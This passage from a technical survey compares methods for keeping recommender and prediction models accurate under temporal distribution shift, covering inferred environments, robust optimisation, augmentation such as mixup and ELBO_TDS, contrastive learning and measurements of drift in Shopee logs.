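A safer approach limits what the grouping can depend on. ZIN, a 2022 method, assigns environments from an auxiliary variable such as time. One network maps the variable to environment memberships that make the invariance penalty large, while the predictor is trained to keep it small. The grouping network doesn't take outcomes as input, so it can't just separate buyers from non-buyers. The auxiliary variable must still carry information about how the misleading relations change. TIVA, from 2023, searches for attributes unrelated to the label and uses them in place of the auxiliary variable.

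In their 2026 work on reweighting difficult examples, Wang and colleagues compared these methods on house prices. They trained on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and tested on houses built from 1950 to 2000, normalising prices within each building year.

| Method | Basis for environments | Mean squared error | Error in worst test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 0.466 | 0.642 |
| IRM | Decade built | 0.483 | 0.657 |
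| EIIL | Reference model's errors | 0.883 | 0.931 |
| ZIN | Year built | 0.353 | 0.518 |
| TIVA | Attributes unrelated to price | 0.359 | 0.466 |
| Wang and colleagues | Decade built | 0.396 | 0.546 |
| Wang and colleagues | Year built, inferred groups | 0.345 | 0.457 |

IRM did slightly worse than ERM when the data was grouped by decade, while ZIN's error was 24% lower than ERM's. EIIL's error was nearly twice ERM's, perhaps because the reference model had learned mostly useful relations. On a coloured-digit task, where ordinary training is known to pick up the misleading colour, EIIL reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for IRM when it was given the environments.

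The advantage of inferred groups over decades is less certain than it appears in the table. In a follow-up with five runs instead of three, the method of Wang and colleagues had an error of 0.408 with inferred groups and 0.415 with decades, a negligible difference given the variation between runs. A soft grouping, in which half of each house's weight went to its own decade and the other half was spread evenly over all decades, gave an error of 0.392. Sharp boundaries therefore don't seem to matter much when change is gradual.

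Time information was useful for inferring environments from building years: when Wang and colleagues shuffled the years first, the error rose from 0.408 to 0.512. On census data, where the task is to predict income, accuracy was 84.4% with or without shuffling, and the inferred environments barely matched the real demographic groups even before shuffling. The environments therefore didn't cause the improvement in predictions on that data. An operator can easily run the same check. If shuffled dates work as well as real ones, the invariance penalty isn't using any information about time.

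For continuous streams, inference can also use the order of events. *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (2024) fits a separate regression for each environment, assigns examples to environments using those regressions, and repeats both steps. It also encourages neighbouring times to share an environment, which reduces arbitrary jumps between environments but could blur the start of a promotion, when adjacent days differ.

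*Beyond Invariance* (2026) tested both chronological groups and groups inferred from internal representations, on data that combine inputs such as text and video. Its method diagnoses shift in each underlying factor separately instead of requiring the whole representation to be stable. The method kept its advantage on shifted data with chronological groups, and it remained effective with inferred groups when no explicit environment attributes were available.

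### Weighting item groups by their trend

New items are a difficult case for recommenders because they have no clicks to learn from. A model must judge them from features such as a thumbnail or a description, and these change as fashions change. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporally and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Cold-Start Recommendation*, cluster items by their features and divide the interactions into time periods. Group DRO would concentrate on the item group with the highest loss, even if that group is disappearing. Their method also favours groups whose updates would help in recent periods. It scores group *j* by

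$$(1-\lambda)\,\bar L_j+\lambda\Big\langle g_j,\ \sum_t\sum_i\beta_t\,g_{i,t}\Big\rangle,\qquad \beta_t=\exp(pt).$$

Here $\bar L_j$ is group *j*'s average loss, $g_j$ is its gradient, and $g_{i,t}$ is the gradient for group *i* in period *t*. The inner product is large when a training step for group *j* would also reduce losses elsewhere, especially in later periods. With three periods and the chosen *p* of 0.2, the latest period gets 40% of the weight. The method assumes that recent trends will continue, which differs from assuming invariance.

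Lin and colleagues added the method to CLCRec, a recommender that links item features to patterns in user behaviour. They compared it with S-DRO, which protects the worst-served groups without using time periods, and InvRL, an invariant-learning recommender also built on CLCRec. The table shows recall@20 on later interactions.

| Method | Amazon, existing items | Amazon, new items | Short videos, existing items | Short videos, new items |
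|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLCRec | 0.0200 | 0.0135 | 0.1135 | 0.0623 |
| InvRL | 0.0183 | 0.0150 | 0.0899 | 0.0754 |
| CLCRec with S-DRO | 0.0237 | 0.0144 | 0.1173 | 0.0719 |
| CLCRec with the temporal method | 0.0237 | 0.0166 | 0.1180 | 0.0761 |

The temporal method raised recall for new items by more than a fifth on both datasets. InvRL also improved recommendations of new items but worsened those of existing items. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to InvRL discarding information that changes but still helps predict clicks on existing items.

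It is less clear how much of the gain comes from tracking time. On the short-video data, removing the trend term lowered recall for new items to 0.0622, no better than CLCRec alone, yet S-DRO reached 0.0719 without any such term. The temporal method also raised overall recall by about a tenth on a third dataset, from the video app Kwai. That dataset lacked usable timestamps and was split at random, so the test had no future period to predict, and at least some of the benefit must have another source.

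### Swapping the changing part

Another approach creates environments inside the model. *Disentangled Dynamic Graph Attention Network for Out-of-distribution Sequential Recommendation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents users and items as a network whose links change over time. Its model, I-DIDA, summarizes each user's history in two parts, one meant to capture stable interests and the other to capture changing patterns, such as what is popular in a community.

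During training, I-DIDA keeps a user's stable summary and label but replaces the changing summary with one from another user or another time. It repeats this swap many times and penalises the variance of the resulting losses, so that predictions depend less on the changing summary. It also clusters the changing summaries into environments and penalises differences in loss between those environments, much as V-REx does.

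The approach assumes that $P(y\mid x)$ is fixed, which rules out concept drift, and that the stable summary contains everything needed to predict the label. If a discount caused a purchase, replacing the discount but keeping the purchase label creates a false example.

For recommendation, Zhang and colleagues combined I-DIDA with SASRec, a standard model of item sequences. On Amazon beauty products, the combined model ranked the correct item in the top five 24.5% of the time, compared with 19.3% for SASRec alone and 23.4% for the strongest competitor. On the film-rating dataset MovieLens-1M, the figures were 60.5%, 54.4% and 59.0%. The test item was each user's last one, so these results don't measure accuracy after a common cutoff date. The combined model also used network information that SASRec lacks, which may account for part of the gain.

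A separate test on academic collaborations isolates the effect of inferred environments. Zhang and colleagues added features that predicted future links well in training but poorly in testing. Under the strongest shift, swapping alone gave an AUC of 0.726, and adding inferred environments raised it to 0.749. Under the two milder shifts, the increase was about 0.001. Most of the benefit therefore came from swapping. Training time per pass rose by less than 5%.

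*Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) instead infers a distribution over environments and uses it to learn two complementary masks, which select the stable and changing dimensions of each representation. This method too requires the data to contain a stable part sufficient for prediction.

### Retrieval without environments

*Retrieval and Distill* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes using old data without dividing it into environments. For each new example *x*, the system searches a fixed archive for similar records $x_s$. According to the paper's "Temporal Invariance of Association" theorem, $P(x_s\mid x)$ stays constant even though $P(y\mid x,x_s)$, the chance of a click given the example and its matches, changes.

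The claim is true only because a fixed search rule applied to a fixed archive always returns the same records for the same input. It would be true even if the archive contained random numbers, so it isn't evidence that anything about user behaviour is stable. It also stops being true when the operator adds records to the archive.

The trained system also goes beyond what the theorem covers. Its retrieval network learns to weight the matched records by predicting old clicks, so the weights depend on the relation that changes. When Zheng and colleagues tested a model trained only on the old data, its AUC on later days was often about 0.5, no better than chance. The system became useful after they combined the network with an ordinary click model and trained on recent data.

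With that recent training, a standard click model's AUC rose from 0.679 to 0.861 on the Taobao dataset and from 0.895 to 0.947 on Tmall, another Alibaba shopping site. The Tmall test days were 11 and 12 November 2015, during the annual Singles' Day sale. Searching an archive for every request is slow, so the researchers also trained a small network to imitate the retrieval network. This version kept only part of the gain, with AUCs of 0.727 on Taobao and 0.903 on Tmall.

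Zheng and colleagues also trained the retrieval network on recent data alone to check whether old data helped. On Taobao, AUC with the same click model was 0.723, compared with 0.826 when the network had learned from old data. But there were 53 times as many old examples as recent ones, and the researchers attribute the gain to the larger volume. They also don't report results for an ordinary click model trained first on old data and then on recent data. Without that baseline, the results show that old logs can provide a useful starting point, but not that retrieval finds lasting relations.

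### The cost of keeping past windows

Most environment-based methods need access to the old examples during training. IRM's penalty depends on the gradient in each window under the model's current weights, and CORAL's depends on the model's current features. Both change at every training step, so a saved gradient or covariance matrix is soon out of date. With 12 weekly windows, an operator who updates daily and uses all the data would process 84 days of logs at each update.

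In their streaming tests, Yao and colleagues set no limit on how much old data the invariant methods could keep, while a replay-based method could store only 1,000 examples. They suggest that future work develop more memory-efficient invariant methods. A fair comparison for a production system would give every method the same storage and computing time.

Sampling the old windows reduces the amount of data to process but makes the penalty noisier. In the original two-period badge example, drift contributes about 0.02 to the penalty, so keeping the sampling error to a tenth of that takes roughly 500 views per window. A badge shown on millions of products easily gets that many views, but a rarely viewed product may not. Dividing the data by item group as well as by time leaves even fewer views in each environment. Lin and colleagues found that a moderate number of periods worked best and that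 too many made training unstable.

Training repeatedly on the same old clicks can also cause overfitting, which is one suggested reason why replay lowered accuracy at Shopee. An invariance penalty that revisits 12 old windows at every update carries the same risk. Before adding the penalty, an operator should therefore train ordinary ERM on the same stored examples to see whether replay alone helps or hurts.

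## The case for augmentation: simulating change during training

*Augmentation* means training on altered copies of examples. If an operator can imitate likely changes in the inputs, the model can learn to ignore those changes before they happen. Augmentation can work from today's log alone, without environment labels, whereas invariant learning needs logs from several past periods that differ in a useful way.

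### Learning to ignore a fluctuation

Suppose a model predicts demand for a product from its click rate over the past three days. The click rate is the sum of the product's lasting popularity, with variance 1 across products, and a temporary fluctuation, with variance *V*. Only lasting popularity affects future demand. A model that multiplies the click rate by *a* has an expected squared error of $(1-a)^2+a^2V$, which is smallest when $a=1/(1+V)$.

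In a calm week *V* is 0.1, so training on that week's log gives a coefficient of 0.91. In a turbulent week *V* is 1 and the best coefficient is 0.5. The operator can get that coefficient from the calm log by adding random noise with a variance of 0.9 to each recorded click rate and leaving the labels unchanged.

| Training data | Coefficient | Error in a calm week | Error in a turbulent week |
|---|---|---|---|
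| Calm week as recorded | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Calm week with added noise | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

The operator could train the model without data from a turbulent week, but had to guess how large the fluctuations would be. Augmentation also triples the error in calm weeks, so it lowers the average error only if more than about 35% of weeks are turbulent. The example assumes that the fluctuation has no effect on demand. If a discount caused it, a model that ignores it would lose useful information.

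### Mixup and LISA

Adding noise requires someone to decide which alterations are harmless. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed a generic alternative that blends two randomly chosen training examples and their labels:

$$\tilde x=\gamma x_i+(1-\gamma)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\gamma y_i+(1-\gamma)y_j .$$

The share $\gamma$ is a random number between 0 and 1 from a symmetric Beta distribution, whose single parameter controls how often the blends are close to even. For example, a blend of 70% buyer and 30% non-buyer has a purchase label of 0.7. Averaging two user IDs is meaningless, so a recommender would have to blend their embeddings.

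On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, mixup cut one network's error from 5.6% to 4.2%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, the final error was 6.4% with mixup and 16.6% without. This is encouraging for logs full of accidental clicks, but the test images in both experiments came from the same distribution as the training images.

Mixup doesn't remove a misleading correlation. In the first period of the promotion-badge example, the badge has a correlation of 0.8 with purchase. Blending random pairs shrinks the covariance and both variances by the same factor, so the correlation stays at 0.8.

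Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, therefore choose the pairs deliberately. Their method, LISA, blends examples with the same label from different domains (their word for environments), or examples with different labels from the same domain. If the badge is the domain, blending a buyer who saw it with a buyer who didn't leaves the label at "purchase", while the badge value averages zero. Blending a buyer and a non-buyer who both saw the badge leaves the badge fixed while the label varies. Either way, the badge's correlation with the label disappears. The preference feature still rises and falls with the label, so the model learns to use that.

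On a set of celebrity photographs, LISA reached 89.3% accuracy on the worst-served group, compared with 47.8% for ERM. Giving small groups more weight reached 83.3%, so most of the gain didn't require blending. Across the four datasets with strong misleading correlations, LISA beat reweighting by 1.2 to 7.3 points.

However, LISA needs more than today's log. Blending across weeks requires the operator to keep the older weeks, and using weeks as domains doesn't stop the model from relying on the badge, because a blend of buyers from the two badge periods still has an average badge value of 0.7. To remove the correlation, the operator has to identify the badge as a suspected misleading feature, as with group DRO. On three datasets where domain and label were only weakly related, Yao and colleagues got their best results by ignoring domains and blending any examples with the same label. That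 version needs no domain labels, but it cannot target a particular misleading feature.

### The generating process behind ELBO_TDS

ELBO_TDS is the most complete attempt at a recommender that uses neither history nor environment labels. Zhu and colleagues, from Shopee and universities, posted it in November 2025 and revised it a year later. The name combines "evidence lower bound", a standard training objective for models with hidden variables, with "temporal distribution shift".

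The method starts from an assumption about how each record comes about. A user has stable factors *s*, such as lasting tastes, and time-varying factors *v*, such as the effects of a season or a sale. Together these determine a hidden representation *z*, which produces both the recorded features *x* and the label *y*:

$$(s,v)\;\rightarrow\; z\;\rightarrow\;(x,y).$$

Each item has its own stable factors, time-varying factors and representation, and the label depends on both the user's and the item's representations. Once *z* is known, *s* and *v* provide no further information about the features or the label, so if a sale makes people buy more, that effect has to pass through *z*.

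The log contains only *x* and *y*. To account for the unobserved variables, Zhu and colleagues make several altered copies of each record and treat them as the same user or item under different time-varying factors. The copies share the same *s* by construction, so any difference between them represents change over time.

### Deriving the lower bound

The aim is to make the recorded features and labels as probable as possible given the stable factors. (To keep the notation short, *x*, *z* and *s* here cover the user and the item together.) Since *z* is hidden, the probability is an average over all its possible values:

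$$p(x,y\mid s)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(z\mid s)\,dz,\qquad p(z\mid s)=\int p(z\mid s,v)\,p(v)\,dv .$$

The integral on the right averages over the time-varying factors, so *v* drops out of the objective. Its only remaining effect is on the width of $p(z\mid s)$. If this distribution is narrow, a user's representation hardly changes over time.

The integral over *z* is too hard to compute for a neural network. The standard solution is to train an encoder $q(z\mid x)$ that guesses which representations are plausible for a given record. Multiplying and dividing by *q* changes nothing:

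$$\log p(x,y\mid s)=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(z\mid s)}{q(z\mid x)}\right].$$

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives a lower bound with four terms:

$$\log p(x,y\mid s)\;\ge\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x\mid z)]}_{\text{reconstruction}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y\mid z)]}_{\text{prediction}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z\mid s)]}_{\text{prior}}+\underbrace{H(q)}_{\text{entropy}} .$$

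The gap between the two sides measures how far the encoder's estimate is from the correct distribution of *z* given the features, the label and the stable factors. Raising the bound can therefore make the data more probable, improve the encoder, or both.

The reconstruction term is high when a second network, the decoder, can recover the features from *z*, so maximizing it trains the encoder to keep individual detail. The prediction term is the usual reward for fitting the label.

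The prior term is high when *z* lies where the stable factors would put it. Nobody knows where that is, but the altered copies of one record should all lie near the same place. If the representations of *J* copies are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$ around a centre that could be anywhere, averaging over the unknown centre turns the term into

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\|z^j-\bar z\|^2+\text{constant},$$

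where $\bar z$ is the mean of the copies' representations. Maximising it pulls the copies together.

Entropy measures how spread out the encoder's output distribution is. Zhu and colleagues fix the encoder's variance at 1, so the entropy of a *d*-dimensional representation is $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi e)$ for every input. Because this term is constant, it can be left out of the training objective.

A single feature shows how reconstruction and the prior conflict. Suppose the feature has a variance of 1 across all altered copies, and a share *V* of that variance comes from the alterations. The encoder multiplies the feature by *a* and adds noise with a variance of 1. The best linear decoder then has a squared error of $1/(1+a^2)$, while the alterations spread the copies around their centre by $a^2V$. If we weight these two terms equally and ignore the label, their sum is lowest when $1+a^2=1/\sqrt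 V$. The decoder can then recover a share $1-\sqrt V$ of the feature's variance.

The representation preserves 80% of the feature if alterations account for 4% of the variance, 50% if they account for 25%, and 20% if they account for 64%. With no reconstruction term, the best *a* is zero and the feature disappears. The operator's choice of alterations largely determines what the representation keeps, and the prediction term has to preserve any heavily altered feature that helps predict purchases.

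### The final loss

Training minimises the negative of these terms, with a weight $\alpha$ on the *self-supervised* part, the part that uses no labels. Apart from constant factors, the loss for user *u* and item *i* is

$$\mathcal L=-\log p(y\mid\mu_u,\mu_i)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{J}\ \sum_{k\in\{u,i\}}\Big[\log p(x_k^{j}\mid z_k^{j})+\log p(z_k^{j}\mid s_k)\Big].$$

Here $\mu_u$ and $\mu_i$ are the encoder's noise-free outputs for the unaltered record, and $x_k^j$ and $z_k^j$ are the features and noisy representation of altered copy *j*. The label enters only through the unaltered record. On the Shopee data, the prediction loss also includes a term for the order of the items in each list.

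The derivation explains why the loss includes each term, but the weights come from tuning. The bound weights prediction and reconstruction equally, whereas Zhu and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ and ended up with 0.001 on the Shopee data and 5 or 10 on the KuaiRand video data. At such values the loss no longer bounds the probability of the log.

The method adds little computation to a daily update. The altered copies pass through a small encoder and decoder but skip the main prediction network, so training requires only *J* extra encodings and decodings per record. The decoder isn't used to serve predictions. Training also uses each day's data only once, which avoids replay's risk of overfitting to old clicks.

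### One shopper's record

Zhu and colleagues chose the alterations after measuring how three types of feature fluctuated in Shopee's logs. They sort each statistic, such as a click rate, into equal-width bins and move it by up to *r* bins:

$$B'=\min\big(\max(B+\epsilon,\,0),\,B_{\max}\big),\qquad \epsilon\in\{-r,\dots,r\}\ \text{with equal probability}.$$

The augmentation randomly masks entries in action histories and sets some category embeddings to zero. Each augmented copy of a record changes only a random subset of the features, so it stays close to a record that could really occur. The reported settings are *r* = 2, a rate of 0.2 for both masking and embedding dropout, and four copies per record.

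An invented shopper who buys phone accessories might produce a copy like this:

| Feature | Recorded value | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate, last three days | Bin 6 | Bin 8 |
| Purchase rate, last three days | Bin 1 | Bin 1 (not selected) |
| Purchase history | Phone, case, charger, earphones, power bank | Phone, *masked*, charger, earphones, power bank |
| Favourite category | Phones | Embedding set to zero |
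| City | Jakarta | Jakarta (not selected) |

Three more copies would differ in other ways. If masking applies to each entry independently, a selected history of five purchases stays unchanged about a third of the time. The encoder maps all four copies to representations, the prior term pulls these closer together, and the decoder is trained to recover each copy's features. Separately, the model uses the unaltered record to predict whether the shopper bought the item on offer.

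Equal-width bins suit some statistics better than others. If each bin is one percentage point wide, a move of two bins can take a click rate from 30.5% to 32.5%, which hardly matters, or a purchase rate from 0.5% to 2.5%, a fivefold increase. Because the rule stops at zero, it also pushes low values upwards on average. A value in bin 1 ends up in bin 0 with a probability of 40% and in bins 1, 2 and 3 with 20% each, for a mean of 1.2. Purchase rates are mostly low, so this could affect many products. Bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale might imitate real fluctuations better.

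### Whether contrastive learning loses individual detail

A more common way to use altered copies is *contrastive learning*, which trains an encoder to recognise two copies of the same example among copies of others. Its usual loss, InfoNCE, is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}+\sum_{m=1}^{k}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,z_m^-)/\tau}},$$

where $z^+$ represents another copy of the same example, the $z_m^-$ represent *k* other examples (the negatives), and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much the most similar negatives count.

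Zhu and colleagues argue that this loss allows *representation collapse*, in which different inputs get nearly the same representation and individual details disappear. In their example, some shoppers who like iPhones care little about price and want the newest model. An encoder that merely groups all the iPhone fans together would miss this difference, and the recommender would show some of them the wrong phone.

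Their formal argument is a bound. For the user side, and similarly for the item side, they show that

$$\mathcal L_{\text{InfoNCE}}\;\ge\;-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

The expression on the right has the same prior term as ELBO_TDS, but it replaces the reconstruction term with $-\log p(z)$, which rewards spreading representations over the available space. Nothing in the expression requires *z* to retain enough information to recover the features.

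The bound shows what InfoNCE doesn't enforce, but it doesn't show that collapse must follow. The loss penalises the simplest kind of collapse, because two iPhone fans can serve as each other's negatives. In an example with a temperature of 0.2, a shopper who is an iPhone fan has two negatives, another iPhone fan and a gardener whose similarity to the shopper is 0. If the shopper's own copy and the other fan both have a similarity of 1 to the shopper, the loss is 0.70. Lowering the other fan's similarity to 0.8 reduces the loss to 0.32.

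But the encoder can separate the two fans by any difference that survives the alterations. If they live in different cities, it can use the city and ignore their attitudes to price. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it keeps or discards a given feature, assuming uniformly distributed features and an unlimited number of negatives.

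Robinson and colleagues then trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss represented colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the negatives harder to tell apart reversed the pattern. They explain this with a second result, that the best encoder ignores any feature shared by all the examples being compared. Comparing iPhone fans only with each other would push the encoder to record differences such as price sensitivity, but it would no longer record that they like iPhones.

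The loss of detail is a real risk, and its size depends on the method. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports that SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, suppresses features severely, and that MoCo-v2, another contrastive method, does so more mildly. Researchers also disagree about how different the two kinds of objective are. *InfoNCE is a Variational Autoencoder* (Aitchison and Ganev, 2021) shows that with unlimited samples and a particular prior, InfoNCE equals the log probability of the data under a generative model, up to a constant. The lack of an explicit reconstruction term therefore doesn't by itself make InfoNCE a worse model of the inputs.

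The best evidence that reconstruction helps comes from images. *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning* (Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen, 2024), from which Zhu and colleagues adapted their bound, divides an image into content, which all its altered copies share, and style, which differs between them. Images reconstructed from contrastive representations lost style, such as the orientation of a handwritten digit. A model trained on the full bound kept more style and did better on tasks that needed it, by 14.8% on celebrity photographs, but it remained behind contrastive methods at recognising the main object in complex images.

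That result supports ELBO_TDS less directly than it may seem to. Bizeul and colleagues use "style" to mean whatever the alterations change, and in ELBO_TDS the alterations stand for temporary fluctuations. Reconstruction therefore preserves some of the variation that the model is supposed to ignore. The iPhone fan's indifference to price is a stable trait, so it would count as content unless the alterations hide it, for example by masking the purchases that reveal it.

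Reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the trait survives either. Shopee's encoder compresses 3,502 input values to 512, so it must lose some information. If the reconstruction loss is squared error, the encoder minimizes it by keeping whatever varies most across records, which may not be what predicts purchases. Losing a detail that distinguishes a few shoppers adds little to the total error.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (2020) argues that contrastive training can get stuck near the lowest loss while still discarding features, and adds a predictive loss to push it out. Robinson and colleagues note that earlier work combining contrastive learning with an autoencoder, which reconstructs its inputs, preserved some features at the expense of others. They instead make the comparison harder by moving the matching copy's representation slightly away from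 the example's and the negatives' representations slightly towards it, which reduced suppression without a decoder. Teams training a recommender with InfoNCE could try this before switching to reconstruction.

### Changes that altered copies cannot imitate

Zhu and colleagues describe their augmentation as a loose form of counterfactual reasoning, or reasoning about what would have happened under other conditions. A strict version would infer the hidden factors behind a record, change the time-varying ones, and generate both new features and a new label. ELBO_TDS generates only the features, because a credible new label would require a causal model of how purchases respond to change, and a wrong one could make predictions worse.

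This leaves out concept drift, although Zhu and colleagues point out that a promotion changes both the features and the chance of a purchase given those features. In the luxury item example, a model trained on ordinary days still predicts the ordinary purchase rate for every altered copy, so augmentation does not reduce its error on promotion day.

Augmentation can make this worse. Suppose the size of the discount is one of the binned statistics. Moving it by two bins and pulling the copies' representations together trains the encoder to treat discounts of different sizes as similar. The real labels work against this only if the recent log contains enough variation in discounts to show their effect. Keeping the label on the altered copies wouldn't solve the problem, because a shopper who declined a phone at full price might have bought it at half price.

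The alterations also don't simulate some changes in the inputs. As described, they change each feature separately, but a sale changes many features together. If a promotion raises ten click-rate statistics by two bins each, independent shifts have about a one in ten million chance of reproducing that pattern in one copy, even if the copy alters all ten. Masking can remove actions from a history, but it can't add the extra items that shoppers put in their carts while they wait for a sale.

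Dropping category embeddings is more realistic for new products, because the model has not yet trained their embeddings. A model trained with an item's category or ID often missing learns to use the remaining features. A click rate inflated by last week's promotion resembles the opening example, where the fluctuation does little to predict future demand and the model does better to give it less weight.

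For slower changes, Zhu and colleagues keep the ordinary daily update and claim only that augmentation helps over short periods when preferences are fairly stable. Learning an abrupt change in how people respond requires labels from people who faced similar conditions. For example, to learn how a half-price offer affects purchases, an operator has to keep logs from earlier discount sales or first test the offer on a small group of shoppers.

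## Does user behaviour vary around a stable core or keep moving away?

Invariant learning and augmentation both rely on some part of user behaviour staying stable over time, whereas frequent retraining relies only on the near future resembling the recent past. If behaviour fluctuates around a stable core, a model that ignores the fluctuations should predict better, but if behaviour keeps moving away, the core that the model learned will go out of date.

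The theory behind ELBO_TDS takes the first view, but only within a "manageable time window". How long that window lasts is an empirical matter.

### Two ways to measure change

The *coefficient of variation* is a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean. A click rate that averages 4% with a standard deviation of 2% has a coefficient of 0.5. The coefficient does not depend on the order of the values, so a click rate that fluctuates around a fixed average can have the same coefficient as one that climbs steadily through the same values.

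*Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares two distributions, *P* and *Q*, with their average $M=(P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}.$$

The divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a shop sells only phones and clothes, and phones rise from 50% to 60% of clicks, the divergence is about 0.007. An operator can compare every later day with the same first day and see whether the divergence levels off or keeps growing.

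### Fluctuation at Shopee

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied both measures to Shopee's logs in *A Probabilistic Framework for Temporal Distribution Generalization in Industry-Scale Recommender Systems*, the first version of the ELBO_TDS paper. Three-day click and purchase rates had coefficients of variation of around 3 to 5. For histories, they counted the past purchases that matched items that often occur together with the current one, and this count had a coefficient of variation of about 0.4 over 30 days. For categorical features, such as user demographics and product categories, the divergence between day 0 and day 13 was only slightly higher than between day 0 and day 1. They conclude that fluctuations stay within bounds and don't build up much.

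The coefficients of variation are weak evidence for this. The coefficient of *n* non-negative values can't exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is about 5.4 for 30 daily values, so some bound is guaranteed. A coefficient of 3 is also not small. If a product gets equal traffic every day but clicks on only one day of the month, its three-day click rate has a coefficient of 3.

A high coefficient doesn't prove that behaviour changed, either. If a product's true purchase rate is always 0.5% and it gets 20 views in three days, sampling noise alone gives a coefficient of 3.2. Augmentation should teach the model to ignore that kind of fluctuation, but the coefficient doesn't separate it from a real change in demand. The measure for histories depends only on the size of the matched set, so it would stay the same if five other related purchases replaced the original five.

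The divergence of categorical features is better evidence because it depends on the gap between days. For small changes, JSD is roughly proportional to the squared differences between the two distributions. Temporary fluctuations therefore add the same amount at every gap, random drift adds an amount proportional to the gap, and a steady trend adds an amount proportional to the square of the gap. The table uses two invented drift rates, each of which makes the divergence 12% higher on day 13 than on day 1.

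| Days after the first day | Fluctuation only | With random drift | With a steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 28 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 6.7 |

Thirteen days are too few to tell these cases apart. The appendix to the same paper describes a "cumulative yet gradual shift" in the categorical data. This is consistent with the main text if the drift is small compared with the daily fluctuations, but it means the core is not fixed.

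### An industrial stream that keeps moving

Wang and colleagues, four of whom also wrote ELBO_TDS, later measured how the mix of items and users changed in another Shopee stream. Its divergence from the first day rose without levelling off, and they give this as part of the explanation for replay's decline there.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different things. Suppose products responsible for 2% of clicks leave a shop every day, and new products take over exactly their share. The divergence between the first day's item distribution and a later day's then equals the share of the first day's clicks that went to products now gone, which is 0.23 after 13 days and 0.84 after 90. If each new product is in the same category as the one it replaces, such as a new phone case for an old one, the divergence between category distributions stays at zero. Users can also change from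 week to week while overall tastes stay the same, since many people shop irregularly.

The later data are also heavily down-sampled, and Wang and colleagues warn that the data don't reflect the statistics of full traffic. With close to a billion items, many will appear in one day's sample and not in another's even if nothing has changed. But this should raise the divergence by a similar amount at every gap, so it doesn't explain why the divergence keeps growing.

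Invariant learning needs $P(y\mid x)$, the relation between inputs and purchases, to be stable, and neither measurement covers it. A shop could replace its whole catalogue while shoppers respond to price and brand exactly as before. This would be pure covariate shift for a model that describes products by their features, but a model that relies on a separate embedding for each product would have to learn new embeddings from scratch.

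Accuracy tests measure the relation more directly. Wang and colleagues compared one of their partly frozen rankers, whose item embeddings stopped changing after day 14, with a version that refreshed them every day. On day 28, the click AUC was 0.7835 with frozen embeddings and 0.7841 with refreshed ones, and the purchase AUC was 0.8991 and 0.8989. Two weeks without a refresh barely changed accuracy, although the ranker's more than 500 features may have partly compensated for the stale embeddings. But the frozen ranker's performance did decline in the 90-day run.

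Other systems show movement sooner. The click-prediction model in *X-split Argus* lost accuracy on each of the first few days after its weights were frozen. Fluctuation around a fixed core would not have caused this steady decline. Spotify's model, by contrast, kept 88% of its initial score after a year. Together, these results suggest that the core moves slowly, with some parts, such as new ads, changing much faster than others.

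For an operator who updates the model daily, a slowly moving core of user behaviour may be as good as a fixed one. Augmentation needs its stable factors to last only until the next update. Frozen weights and stored examples, however, must stay useful for as long as the operator keeps them, and an invariance penalty across 12 weekly windows assumes that a relation has held for three months.

### Sharp features and lasting features

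If some features last longer than others, an operator might choose a model that relies on the lasting ones. Holzinger and Colletti tested whether the type of network matters. Convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in an image, were the most accurate on yearbook photographs from their training period but lost the most accuracy on later years. Frozen pretrained encoders, which are large networks trained beforehand on other images and left unchanged, lost less.

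Holzinger and Colletti argue that the details that best separate the classes in one period, such as hairstyles, are also the first to stop being informative. Maps of which pixels most affected the predictions fit this account. As the cutoff for training photographs moved from 1950 to 1970, the convolutional network came to rely mainly on the eyes, while a plain network with no built-in spatial structure still used the whole image, including the background.

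The task has two roughly balanced classes, so guessing gives about 50%. The last column below, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of its advantage over guessing each model lost on later years.

| Model | Accuracy in own period | Accuracy on later years | Points lost | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
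| Small plain network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| Best frozen encoder (ConvNeXt) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| Steadiest frozen encoder (DINOv3) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

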